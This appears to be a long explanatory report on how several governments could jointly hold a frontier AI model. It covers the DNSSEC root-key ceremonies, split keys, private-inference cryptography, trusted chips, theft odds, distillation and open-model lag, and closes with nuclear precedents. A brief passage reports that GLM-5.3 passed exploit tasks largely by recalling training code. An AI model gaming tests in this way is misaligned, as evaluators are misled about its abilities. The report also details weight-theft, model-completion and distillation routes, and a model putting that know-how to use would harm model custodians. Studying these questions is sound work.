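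When a member leaves, the others can replace the shares without changing the secret. They choose a new line that still starts at 7, say 7 + 5x, which gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. If Corran later combines its old 5 with Arden's new 1, the result is 10, not 7. The others must also destroy their old shares, because if Brisa kept its old 2, Brisa and Corran could still recover 7 together.

Mathematics cannot prove whether Brisa destroyed the old share, so organisations that depend on split keys also use witnesses, logs, outside auditors and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that calculate with a key without releasing it).

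### A working case: the internet's root key

The best-documented arrangement of this kind protects the internet's name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a computer can check that an address is genuine. Each signature depends on a key that another key has signed, and the chain ends at a single root key. Anyone who stole the root key could vouch for false addresses anywhere in the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through a subsidiary that performs the IANA functions. The company Verisign maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the system.

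IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) divides control among people who may not be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign.

| Who | What they hold | How many must act |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN's subsidiary | Two secure sites, in California and Virginia, with modules that contain the key | Several staff in separate roles |
| 14 crypto officers, seven for each site | A metal key to a deposit box at the site, which contains smartcards | Three of seven, to switch on a module |
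| Seven recovery share holders | A smartcard with a share of the key that encrypts the backups | Five of seven, after a disaster |

Only the recovery cards use secret sharing in Shamir's sense. The officers' cards activate a module that already contains the complete root key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists current officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Zimbabwe and Sri Lanka.

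ICANN usually holds a key ceremony four times a year, which goes roughly as follows.

1. A month or two beforehand, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains, Verisign sends over a file with the working keys that it wants the root key to sign for the next quarter.
2. On the day, at least 13 people attend. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records every departure from it, a deputy for each of them, three officers, two people who open the safes, an outside auditor, a Verisign representative and two support staff. ICANN tries to have a fourth officer there in case one can't do the job.
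3. The staff open two safes. One contains the modules and the other the deposit boxes. Each box needs the officer's key and a second key that the administrator keeps.
4. The officers' cards go into the module one at a time. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes, so the protection comes from having the cards.
5. The module signs Verisign's keys, and the officers must stay for as long as it is active.

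A ceremony typically takes three to four hours, and ICANN broadcasts it live. Small departures from the script are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer who had served for two years described the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, as the first without any departures.

To safeguard the backups, each recovery holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. When staff move key material between the sites, they split the packages among couriers so that none of them could reassemble the key. If staff lose track of a package, they must treat the new key as compromised and never use it.

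The two best-known failures happened in early 2020. On 11 February, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California found that the lock on one of the safes had broken. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling it out, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. The delay did no harm, partly because there is a complete replica of the site in Virginia.

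The pandemic was a more serious test because the officers could not travel. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a new ceremony the system's checks would have started failing in July. ICANN's staff proposed several fallbacks, including having officers send in their box keys and drilling the boxes open. On a public mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent in their keys and staff stood in for them at the April ceremony. The staff signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three.

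That was a sensible response to an emergency, and the representatives agreed to it. But it gave the host organisation's employees everything they needed to use the root key by themselves. Even without the officers' consent, they could have drilled the boxes. The cards never leave ICANN's buildings, so the officers' power to refuse depends on publicity and ICANN's reputation. A consortium of governments that didn't trust its host would want each member to keep its share at home, in its own module.

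Replacing the root key has also been slow. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, describes how ICANN postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018, and later abandoned a successor generated in 2023 because the modules holding it were nearing the end of their support. The current key took over on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN called the change complete but was assessing reports of trouble on some systems. A model consortium would find it easier to replace a key, since it would need to update a few members' equipment instead of computers all over the internet.

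### Where the protection ends

The root key works well under this arrangement because it never has to leave the module in usable form. Verisign's file goes in and signatures come out. A model's file key, however, has to turn the scrambled file back into weights that chips can compute with. If those chips are in an ordinary computer, its operator can read the memory and copy the plain weights. Six of nine governments might have to approve the first use, but the operator could then use the copy without the other members' shares.

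Splitting the key protects a model that is not running, such as a backup, a copy in transit or a retired model. To keep control while the model answers requests, the members would have to hide the weights from the machine's operator, which takes special chips or a different kind of cryptography.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect copies of the model made before it was encrypted. ICANN's modules generate the root key internally during a scripted ceremony, which leaves little opportunity for an earlier copy. Training a model takes months on thousands of chips, and engineers save intermediate versions in case something crashes. If an engineer or the hired company kept one of these versions, encrypting the final file would not protect it, and the consortium has no test to show that no such copy exists. If ICANN loses track of a new root key in transit, it can discard the key and generate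 another at the next ceremony. A consortium that lost track of a saved copy would have to decide whether to discard a model that might have cost a billion dollars to train, and doing so wouldn't get the copy back.

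## Can a model be run without any one party holding all of it?

A split key does not hide a model's weights while the model is running, because the computer has to multiply them by numbers made from the question, billions of times for each answer. Reuel and colleagues list the possible ways around this as open problems. Each member could hold some of the model's layers. The members could also compute jointly on numbers that none of them can read, let one machine compute on encrypted numbers, or rely on chips that hide their memory from the operator.

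A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model, so seconds per token is a convenient measure of speed. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 cryptographic systems, reports that an unprotected model with 70 billion weights needs a few hundredths of a second per token on one machine.

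### Giving each member some of the layers

A model's layers run in sequence, each one combining a list of numbers from the layer before with its own weights and passing on a new list. Arden could hold the first third of the layers, Brisa the middle third and Corran the last. Any of the three states could then stop the model by unplugging its own machines, but a power cut in Corran would stop it too. Backup copies would protect against outages, but each one would bring some member closer to having the whole model.

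Splitting a model among the members doesn't change the arithmetic needed to run it, so the main drawback is network delay. Petals, a 2023 system, spread a 70-billion-weight model over many people's machines and reached six tokens a second. At that speed a 500-token answer takes about 80 seconds, which is slow but usable.

The weakness is that each state can read its own layers, and might be able to rebuild the missing ones by training. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, named this the model completion problem and measured it at DeepMind. They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, reset one layer or block of layers to random values, and retrained the damaged model with all the original data or games available. Their measure compares the two training bills:

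$$\text{hardness}(\alpha) = \min_{\text{retraining methods}} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{steps to bring the damaged model to level } \alpha}{\text{steps the original training took to reach level } \alpha}\right]$$

Level 0 is the performance of an untrained model, and level 1 is the original model's best performance. A hardness of 1 means that having the remaining layers doesn't reduce the attacker's work at all, while a hardness near 0 means that the attacker can recover the missing part with almost no work.

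The image classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully, and often much less to recover most of their performance. The amount of retraining hardly depended on how many weights were missing. The game-playing agents were harder to repair, because an agent with a scrambled layer plays too badly to generate useful training data. Repair became much easier when the attacker also had recordings of the trained agent's games. Martic and colleagues tried at most four ways of retraining, so a better method could lower the 40% figure. They also expected that removing scattered weights from every layer would protect very little, since networks tolerate such losses well. A consortium should therefore distribute whole layers among its members rather than scattered weights.

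For a model as expensive as Grok 4, 40% of the training cost would be about $190 million. That would deter a criminal gang, but a government rich enough to join the consortium might consider it cheap. The comparison is rough because the 40% figure comes from small networks from 2018 with a single part missing, and a state holding a third of a language model would have far more to rebuild.

Pluralis Research wants strangers to train and run models together over the internet and share the revenue. Its paper *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different leak, in which someone could rejoin repeatedly under new names, receive different layers each time, and eventually collect the whole model. To prevent this, the system keeps changing the weights on both sides of each boundary between participants, in ways that cancel out.

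Suppose Arden's layer multiplies by 3 and Brisa's by 4, so an input of 5 becomes 60. Arden picks a random number, say 2, doubles its weight to 6, and has Brisa halve its weight to 2. The output is still 60, and both sides delete the random number. Next time the random number is 5, and the weights become 30 and 0.4. A thief who combines Arden's 6 from the first round with Brisa's 0.4 from the second gets 12 instead of 60. The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, which makes the mismatch much harder to undo.

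Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with half a billion and one billion weights, and the models' predictions stayed practically the same. With a change every 30 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, the larger model ran about 3% slower and needed 10% more memory. Training smaller models this way took 1.6% longer. When they combined layers taken at different times, the resulting model performed as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. They simulated this on a single machine, so the figures exclude the delays of a real network.

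The scheme also relies on each attacker having only a sliver of the machines. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a matching set of layers within T changes as roughly

$$(T-2)(3pR)^S$$

where p is the attacker's fraction of the machines, R the number of parallel copies of the model and S the number of pieces. With ten copies, ten pieces and an attacker who has a thousandth of the machines, the chance after a year of changes every 30 seconds is below one in a billion. But one of three equal states has a third of the machines. Then 3pR is at least 1, and the formula promises no protection at all.

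States would do better to keep the same layers permanently. The changes would then protect the layers as replacing the shares protects a key, because layers stolen last year would not work with layers stolen this year. Long and colleagues also concede that nobody can inspect the weights of such a model or disable them, which rules out some safety tests. That is awkward for a consortium meant to watch over a dangerous model, although its members could still test the model by asking it questions, and states with fixed layers could still switch it off.

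Splitting a model does little to protect users' privacy. Das and colleagues report that researchers in 2026 reconstructed users' inputs from the numbers that pass between the parts of a split model. Other researchers recovered weights from systems that disguised them by shuffling. Those systems were designed differently from the one at Pluralis, but the attacks are a good reason to be wary of any disguise without a cryptographic proof.

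### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation starts from the same idea as a split key. The members break every weight into random-looking shares and do the arithmetic on the shares, so no member sees a weight.

Adding is easy. If Arden and Brisa each have a share of two numbers, each adds its own two shares and gets a share of the sum. Multiplying takes preparation. Beforehand, a dealer picks random numbers a and b, works out their product c, and gives each state a share of all three. To multiply a weight w by an input x, the states reveal only d = w − a and e = x − b, which look random to anyone who doesn't know a and b. They then use the identity

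$$wx = (a+d)(b+e) = c + db + ea + de$$

For example, the states could multiply a weight of 6 by an input of 7, keeping only remainders after division by 101. The dealer picks a = 10 and b = 20, so c is 200, which leaves a remainder of 99. The states reveal d = 6 − 10 = −4 and e = 7 − 20 = −13. Each state applies the formula to its own shares, and only Arden adds the final term, de.

| | Weight (6) | Input (7) | a (10) | b (20) | c (99) | Share of the result |
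|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 40 | 88 | 60 | 45 | 70 | 71 |
| Brisa | 67 | 20 | 51 | 76 | 29 | 72 |

The results add up to 143, which leaves 42, the right answer. The dealer's numbers are safe to use only once, because if the states used the same a to hide two weights, anyone who saw the revealed numbers could work out the difference between the weights.

A language model also has steps that are not multiplications, such as comparing numbers or turning scores into probabilities. An ordinary chip does these easily, but they take several rounds of messages when states run the model jointly, and Das and colleagues find that they account for most of the overhead.

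The members have to trust each other not to pool their shares and, in most designs, to follow the procedure. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 protect only against participants who follow the procedure while trying to learn what they can. Four protect against participants who cheat. A state that wanted the weights badly enough to break a treaty would presumably also send false numbers, so a consortium would need the stronger protection, which takes more resources to run.

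Das and colleagues also collected published measurements of the costs per token for models with 7 to 13 billion weights and projected them to larger models.

| System | Published, 7–13 billion | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, on GPUs, without preparation | 23–38 seconds | about 2 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| PUMA: three parties, on a fast local network | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes | about 2.6 hours |

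A 500-token answer from the 70-billion-weight model would take about 16 hours with SIGMA, not counting the preparation. For each pass at that size, the dealer supplies about 1.4 terabytes of one-time material, which takes 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network. The parties would also exchange tens of gigabytes per token, which could be a bigger obstacle than the computing if their data centres were in different countries.

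The projections fit the measured range well. When Das and colleagues left out SIGMA's result for 13 billion weights and predicted it from the smaller models, the predicted time was within 8% of the measured one. But a model of 405 billion weights is 31 times the size of the largest model measured, so they trust only the order of magnitude of its projected time.

Progress since then has been modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and its one-time material 20–24% smaller. If that speed-up held for a model with 70 billion weights, each token would still take more than a minute. *FuseFSS* also solves an easier problem than a consortium's, because by default it treats the model as public and hides only the user's question. Since 2024, the largest model run with full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion weights, while leading models now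 have around a trillion. One team ran a model with 70 billion weights, but encrypted only part of it.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a single machine do all the computation on numbers that stay encrypted throughout. In a toy version, the secret key is 1001. Encrypting a digit means adding a random multiple of 10, which serves as noise, and a random multiple of 1001. So 3 might become 3 + 20 + 5005 = 5028, and 4 might become 4 + 10 + 7007 = 7021. Decrypting means taking the remainder after division by 1001 and reading its last digit.

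Someone without the key can add the two encrypted numbers and get 12,049. The remainder is 37, and its last digit is 7, which is 3 + 4. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 35,301,588, with a remainder of 322. Its last digit is 2, which is also the last digit of 3 × 4 = 12.

Multiplying by 5028 once more should give a 6, because 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. Instead it gives 9, because the noise has grown larger than the key and wrapped round. Real schemes use much larger and more complicated numbers, but noise builds up in them too, so the machine has to refresh the encrypted numbers from time to time. This step, called bootstrapping, is one of the largest uses of computing power.

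A consortium could encrypt the weights with its joint public key and let Arden's computers run the model without being able to read it. Each answer would come out encrypted, and the members would have to decrypt it together, so every use would need their approval. But the key that decrypts answers also decrypts weights. If Arden submitted an encrypted weight and claimed it was an answer, the other members could not tell by looking at it. They would need proof that Arden had run the agreed calculation, or would have to repeat it themselves.

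Homomorphic encryption is too slow to be practical for running the most capable models. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for a model with 8 billion weights, with GPU acceleration. NEXUS, another system in the review by Das and colleagues, takes 52 seconds per token on four A100 chips when it processes 32 requests together, and about 28 minutes for a single request. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project that a single request would take about four hours per token with NEXUS and 2.3 hours with BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with multiparty computation.

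Even these figures may make the method look more efficient than it would be for a consortium. Usually, the company running the model can read the weights, and the cryptography hides them only from the customer. A consortium has to hide the weights from the operator, which means multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, and that is less efficient than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one.

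Reuel and colleagues cited a hundredfold slowdown for the best encrypted systems. Das and colleagues put the slowdown at a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold for a language model with 70 billion weights. They also found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of published systems had been tested under conditions similar enough to compare directly, and that was because one team had rebuilt the other's system. A claim that a new system is ten times faster is therefore little help in predicting when a consortium could use it.

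### Chips that hide their memory

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that encrypts data so the machine's operator can't read it. The chip computes on the real weights inside this area, so the arithmetic runs at close to its normal speed. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed statement about the code it has loaded, which assures the members that the machine is running the program they agreed to. A consortium could combine this with a split key.

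1. The members agree on a program that runs the model, and each of them records the program's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. Arden loads the program into the protected area. The chip computes the fingerprint itself and creates a fresh pair of keys, keeping the private one inside.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the fresh public key. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
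4. Each member checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, the member applies its share to the locked file key and encrypts the result so that only this protected area can read it.
5. When enough members have responded, the program unlocks the weights and starts answering questions.

Arden never receives the key or the weights in readable form. If Arden changed the program, the fingerprint would change and the others could withhold their shares of the key. The members would also want the program to delete the key every day or so and request it again. Otherwise they could block only the next restart, and a machine already running could continue for months.

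OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a vendor's version of the same idea, with the builder alone in charge. To turn such a system into shared custody, the members would have to replace the builder with a group that approves both the release of the key and any changes to the conditions. If one member could rewrite the list of approved programs, splitting the key would protect very little.

Reuel and colleagues discuss a related use, in which auditors certify the exact program that serves a model. They expect this to take enough extra computing to limit the method to a few critical systems, but they give no figure. A jointly held frontier model would surely be one of those systems. The extra computing should still be tiny compared with what the cryptographic methods need, since it comes mostly from encrypting data on its way to and between the chips.

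Security is the bigger worry. According to Reuel and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 was the most notable AI chip with such a protected area when they wrote, but the protection mostly did not extend across several chips in a cluster. A frontier model needs many chips at once. Nvidia has since advertised wider protection on newer hardware. Reuel and colleagues were also unsure whether the chips could reliably prove their own identity or what data they were processing, and outsiders had hardly tested them. Independent testers had already found many potential weaknesses in the equivalent feature of ordinary processors.

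The members also have to trust the manufacturer. It could sign a false statement about its chips, by choice or because a government forced it to, and a thief who stole its signing keys could do the same. The members would then send their key material to an unprotected machine. Since Nvidia is American, a consortium meant to restrain the United States would be relying on an American company's signature.

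Researchers have also shown physical attacks on hardware of this kind. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can usually live with that, because the provider has guards and a reputation to lose. In a consortium the provider is Arden, the party that Brisa and Corran want protection from. Arden owns the building, employs the guards and can take as long as it likes. (What a government would obtain by openly seizing the site is a separate question.)

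Manufacturers could put the chips in enclosures that show signs of tampering or erase the chips' secrets when someone opens them. But AI chips run hot and exchange huge amounts of data with other chips, so the enclosure has to let heat out and cables in. Reuel and colleagues found little evidence that such measures work in practice. Brisa and Corran would probably also want their own inspectors and cameras in the building.

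*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing a specially prepared model that anyone can download but that gives useful answers only with a permission code. The owner computes a new code for each question from a secret key. The proposal is for a single owner, but a consortium could split the key and jointly approve every question. The scheme works only if someone who has the whole file and many valid codes still cannot build an unlocked version. That is a demanding requirement, given how readily fine-tuning strips the safeguards from ordinary open-weight models.

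### Which could serve a frontier model today

| Method | Whom the members must trust | Cost on language models | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by layers | Every member, not to rebuild the missing layers and to keep its machines running | Mostly network delay; about 3% more time for the changing weights, on a one-billion-weight model | Each member's own layers, and numbers that can reveal users' questions |
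| Secure multiparty computation | The other members, not to pool shares; in most systems also to follow the procedure, and sometimes a dealer | 23–164 seconds per token at 7–13 billion weights; about 2–27 minutes projected at 70 billion | The model's design, and the length of questions and answers |
| Homomorphic encryption | The key holders, to decrypt only answers | About 1.6 minutes per token at 8 billion weights; about 4 hours projected for a single request at 70 billion | The model's design, and the length of questions and answers |
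| Trusted execution environments | The chipmaker, the approved program and whoever guards the building | Far less than the cryptographic methods | The weights, to anyone who defeats the chip |

Only trusted execution environments look practical for serving a frontier model to many users today. They would protect the model well enough against a thief who got into the network or a dishonest employee without access to the machines. They would delay a determined host state and create evidence of the attack, but relying on them alone would be unwise.

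The members could do better by combining protected chips with model splitting. Arden, Brisa and Corran could each run a third of the layers in protected chips on their own territory. If Arden broke the protection on its own chips, it would get a third of the model and have to rebuild the rest. The model would answer more slowly, and a quarrel or a power cut in any of the three countries would stop the service. A consortium that wanted to run a frontier model this way would probably have to pay for the engineering itself.

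The cryptographic methods may still suit small specialised models. If a few scientists needed to consult a consortium's biology model with 13 billion weights, a 500-token answer would take a little over five hours at SIGMA's 38 seconds per token, plus the preparation. Someone could submit a question in the evening and read the answer the next morning, without any state ever having the weights.

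## Does joint custody keep a model from being stolen or matched?

Joint custody can stop one member from releasing a model alone. Whether it also keeps outsiders from getting the model or its equivalent depends on how many places store a usable copy and how soon outsiders can build something similar themselves.

### Nine copies or nine shares

Suppose nine governments each keep a full copy of the weights, and each has a 5% chance of losing its copy to a thief in a given year. If the nine risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

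$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

A single company with equally good guards would have a 5% risk of theft. One theft is enough to end exclusive control, because the thief can copy the file as often as they like.

Now suppose the nine governments hold shares of a key instead, and any six shares unlock the model. The thief has to steal at least six shares before the members replace them, and the chance of that is

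$$\sum_{k=6}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{9-k} \approx 0.0000012$$

or about one in 870,000. But this holds only while the model is switched off, because a thief at a site that is running it doesn't need the key. The 5% is an invented figure, but it allows a comparison of several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a thief needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One company with one copy | That copy | 5% |
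| Nine members with a full copy each | Any one copy | 37% |
| Nine key shares, model switched off | Six shares | About 1 in 870,000 |
| Nine key shares, model running unencrypted at one site | The running copy | 5% |
| Nine key shares, model running unencrypted at three sites | Any running copy | 14% |
| Three members with a third of the layers each | All three parts | About 1 in 8,000 |

A consortium that runs its model unencrypted at one site is therefore about as exposed to theft as a company with the same guards. MacAskill's plan would spread the data centres over several countries, and Belfield's licensed copies would put a complete model in each participating country, so both could be more exposed than a single company. Chips that hide their memory would restore some of the advantage of key shares, to the extent that they work. Splitting the model's layers gives a very low chance of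 theft in the table, but that chance would rise to about 0.7% if a thief with two of the parts could rebuild the last one by training.

In practice, the risks would be correlated. If all nine members kept their shares in the same brand of security module, one flaw could expose every share. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw would be thousands of times larger than the chance of six separate thefts, so the members should buy their modules from different manufacturers.

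One careless member can also greatly raise the risk of theft when every member has a full copy. If eight members each had a 2% risk of theft and the ninth had 20%, the chance of at least one theft would be 32%, compared with 17% if the ninth were as careful as the others. With key shares, a careless member can lose only its own share.

### Are governments better guards than companies?

Every new member brings officials, technicians and contractors whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, blackmail or hack. Suppliers add to the risk, as when centrifuge designs leaked from the supply chain of Urenco, a jointly owned uranium enrichment company. The usual reply is that governments have vetted staff, secure networks and counter-intelligence services that companies lack.

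The standard measure of security comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation RAND. The report identified 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defined five security levels. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against organised criminals and dishonest insiders, and level 5 against a state's intelligence service that has made the model a priority target.

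Laboratories don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and closed models, the speaker estimates that most frontier laboratories are finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few may be starting on level 4. This is one person's guess, but if roughly right, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model from most of them. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is trying to turn level 5 into a standard companies could adopt. It also describes company security teams that want better protection but try not to slow development.

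Government help could therefore make a large difference, but a consortium isn't the only way to get it. Forethought lists better security as a possible advantage of an international project over private companies, but lists the larger number of actors as a possible security disadvantage compared with a purely American project. A national project could use the same vetted staff and secure networks with fewer people involved, so the usual reply supports government involvement but only weakly supports involving several governments.

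A consortium also has an unusual security problem, because some of the world's most capable intelligence services would belong to its members. Like a company's guards, its guards would have to keep out foreign spies, but they would also have to guard against their colleagues' governments. If Brisa and Corran don't trust Arden to host the model, they will want their own inspectors in the building, and each inspector is another person who could smuggle something out.

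The members could limit these risks by giving each government a key share and letting very few people access the running model. Stealing the model would then be roughly as hard as breaking into the host's data centre, which is good protection if the host reaches level 4 or 5 but poor protection if it stays at level 3.

### Copying a model without its file

Even if joint custody keeps outsiders from stealing the weights, it doesn't stop them from training on the model's answers, learning how its makers built it, or building a rival independently.

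Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires only an account. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. Four billion tokens is eight million answers of 500 tokens each, which a popular service might produce in a day.

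A distilled copy is usually worse than the original. Epoch AI compares R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, with smaller models distilled from it. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than elsewhere. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold.

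Others think distillation matters less. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that it contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and credits the company with scaling up known methods well. Within a week of the release, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. Nobody outside Moonshot can directly check how much distillation contributed to K3.

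The law offers only limited protection. According to @IT, developers complain about breaches of their terms of service rather than copyright because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. A consortium could ban distillation in its treaty, but the ban would bind only its members.

It could also cap the number of questions per account, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or restrict access to a few users. All of these reduce what members get for their money. Forethought's plan promises cheap, restricted access even to countries that don't join, and any of those accounts could be used to collect training data. A member's own laboratory could distil the model through its legitimate accounts into a private version outside joint custody. The other members would have trouble telling this from heavy ordinary use.

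A blocked distiller can also go to another developer. The large American laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A consortium would need similar cooperation from every developer with a comparable model.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. A consortium can lock the weights file and split its key, but researchers have to know the methods to use them. RAND notes in a later report on protecting these methods that they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It considers the problem manageable, since many of the basic precautions are already good industry practice. But a consortium would have more people in those conversations than a company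 does, including inspectors.

Outsiders sometimes need very little information to match a model. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Epoch AI suggests that just learning that something is possible can lead rivals to put more effort into it.

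Computing power is the main obstacle for rivals who build independently. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concludes that better methods, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, though it says the evidence is patchy. If that is right, export controls on chips do more to keep rivals behind than any protection of the weights.

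### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how soon outsiders catch up. The usual method is to find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such comparisons, and the general ones combine many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis.

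Other testers look at hacking, where the danger is more immediate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested both general and hacking abilities. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on Epoch AI's hacking index.

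| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

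The hacking lag was 6–10 months through most of 2025, by AISI's measure. It's hard to say whether it is still shrinking, because the testers use different tasks. Individual results also vary. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models when the British and American institutes tested it on exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Yet when Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, the open model wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, as Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, from April, managed 56. (Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison.)

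Recall of training data may distort such tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular examined successful GLM-5.3 runs on one set of tasks and found that code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of them. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether recall widens or narrows the measured gap.

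The true lead may be longer than the table suggests, because the table uses release dates for closed models and, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lead could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if tighter chip controls and defences against distillation slow them down. But a rival state could have private models better than any its companies publish, which would make the true lead shorter.

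If the lag stays at three to seven months, a model that a consortium took into custody in December 2026 would have an openly available rival between March and July 2027. After that, guarding it would do little to prevent proliferation. The short lag makes custody easier in one respect, because the consortium has to protect each model for only a few months. With nine full copies and a 5% annual risk for each, the chance of a theft is about 21% over six months, compared with 37% over a year. The consortium could relax the guard on older models once rivals to them are available, and concentrate on the newest.

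AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. A consortium could give security teams in all its member countries early access, although more users would also make distillation easier.

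A lead of a few months may be long enough to repair widely used software, but it is probably too short for slower defences such as stockpiling vaccines or replacing old industrial equipment. The consortium could lengthen its lead by outspending everyone else, as MacAskill proposes, or by limiting training outside the project. A longer lead would also make the weights more valuable to a thief, who could gain the whole lead at once, so the consortium would need stronger security as its lead grew.

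## What happened when states tried to share control of nuclear material?

Most plans for shared custody of AI borrow something from nuclear history, because governments have spent eighty years trying to share control of nuclear technology. Uranium is difficult to share safely because the same machines can enrich it for fuel or for bombs. Less than 1% of natural uranium is U-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise that proportion to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for a bomb, so a country that can make reactor fuel can usually make bomb material too.

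| Arrangement | What the states would share | Who would hold it physically |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | Ownership or control of uranium and of the plants that make bomb material | A UN authority, with sites in many countries |
| Urenco, from 1970 | A company and its enrichment technology | Britain and the Netherlands, joined by West Germany in 1985 |
| Eurodif, from 1973 | One enrichment plant and its output | France |
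| IAEA fuel bank, from 2017 | A reserve of reactor fuel | A Kazakh factory, on behalf of the IAEA |
| NATO nuclear sharing, from the 1950s | The job of delivering American bombs | American troops on allied bases |

### A world owner for uranium

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how an international body could control the technology. After seven weeks of work, they concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a ban on the bomb would fail if inspectors were its only safeguard.

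A country could run a legal fuel plant and later switch it to making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the country's intentions. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. An agency that did no research wouldn't recognise a new kind of plant, and good scientists wouldn't want to work for it. Each country's suspicion that the others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

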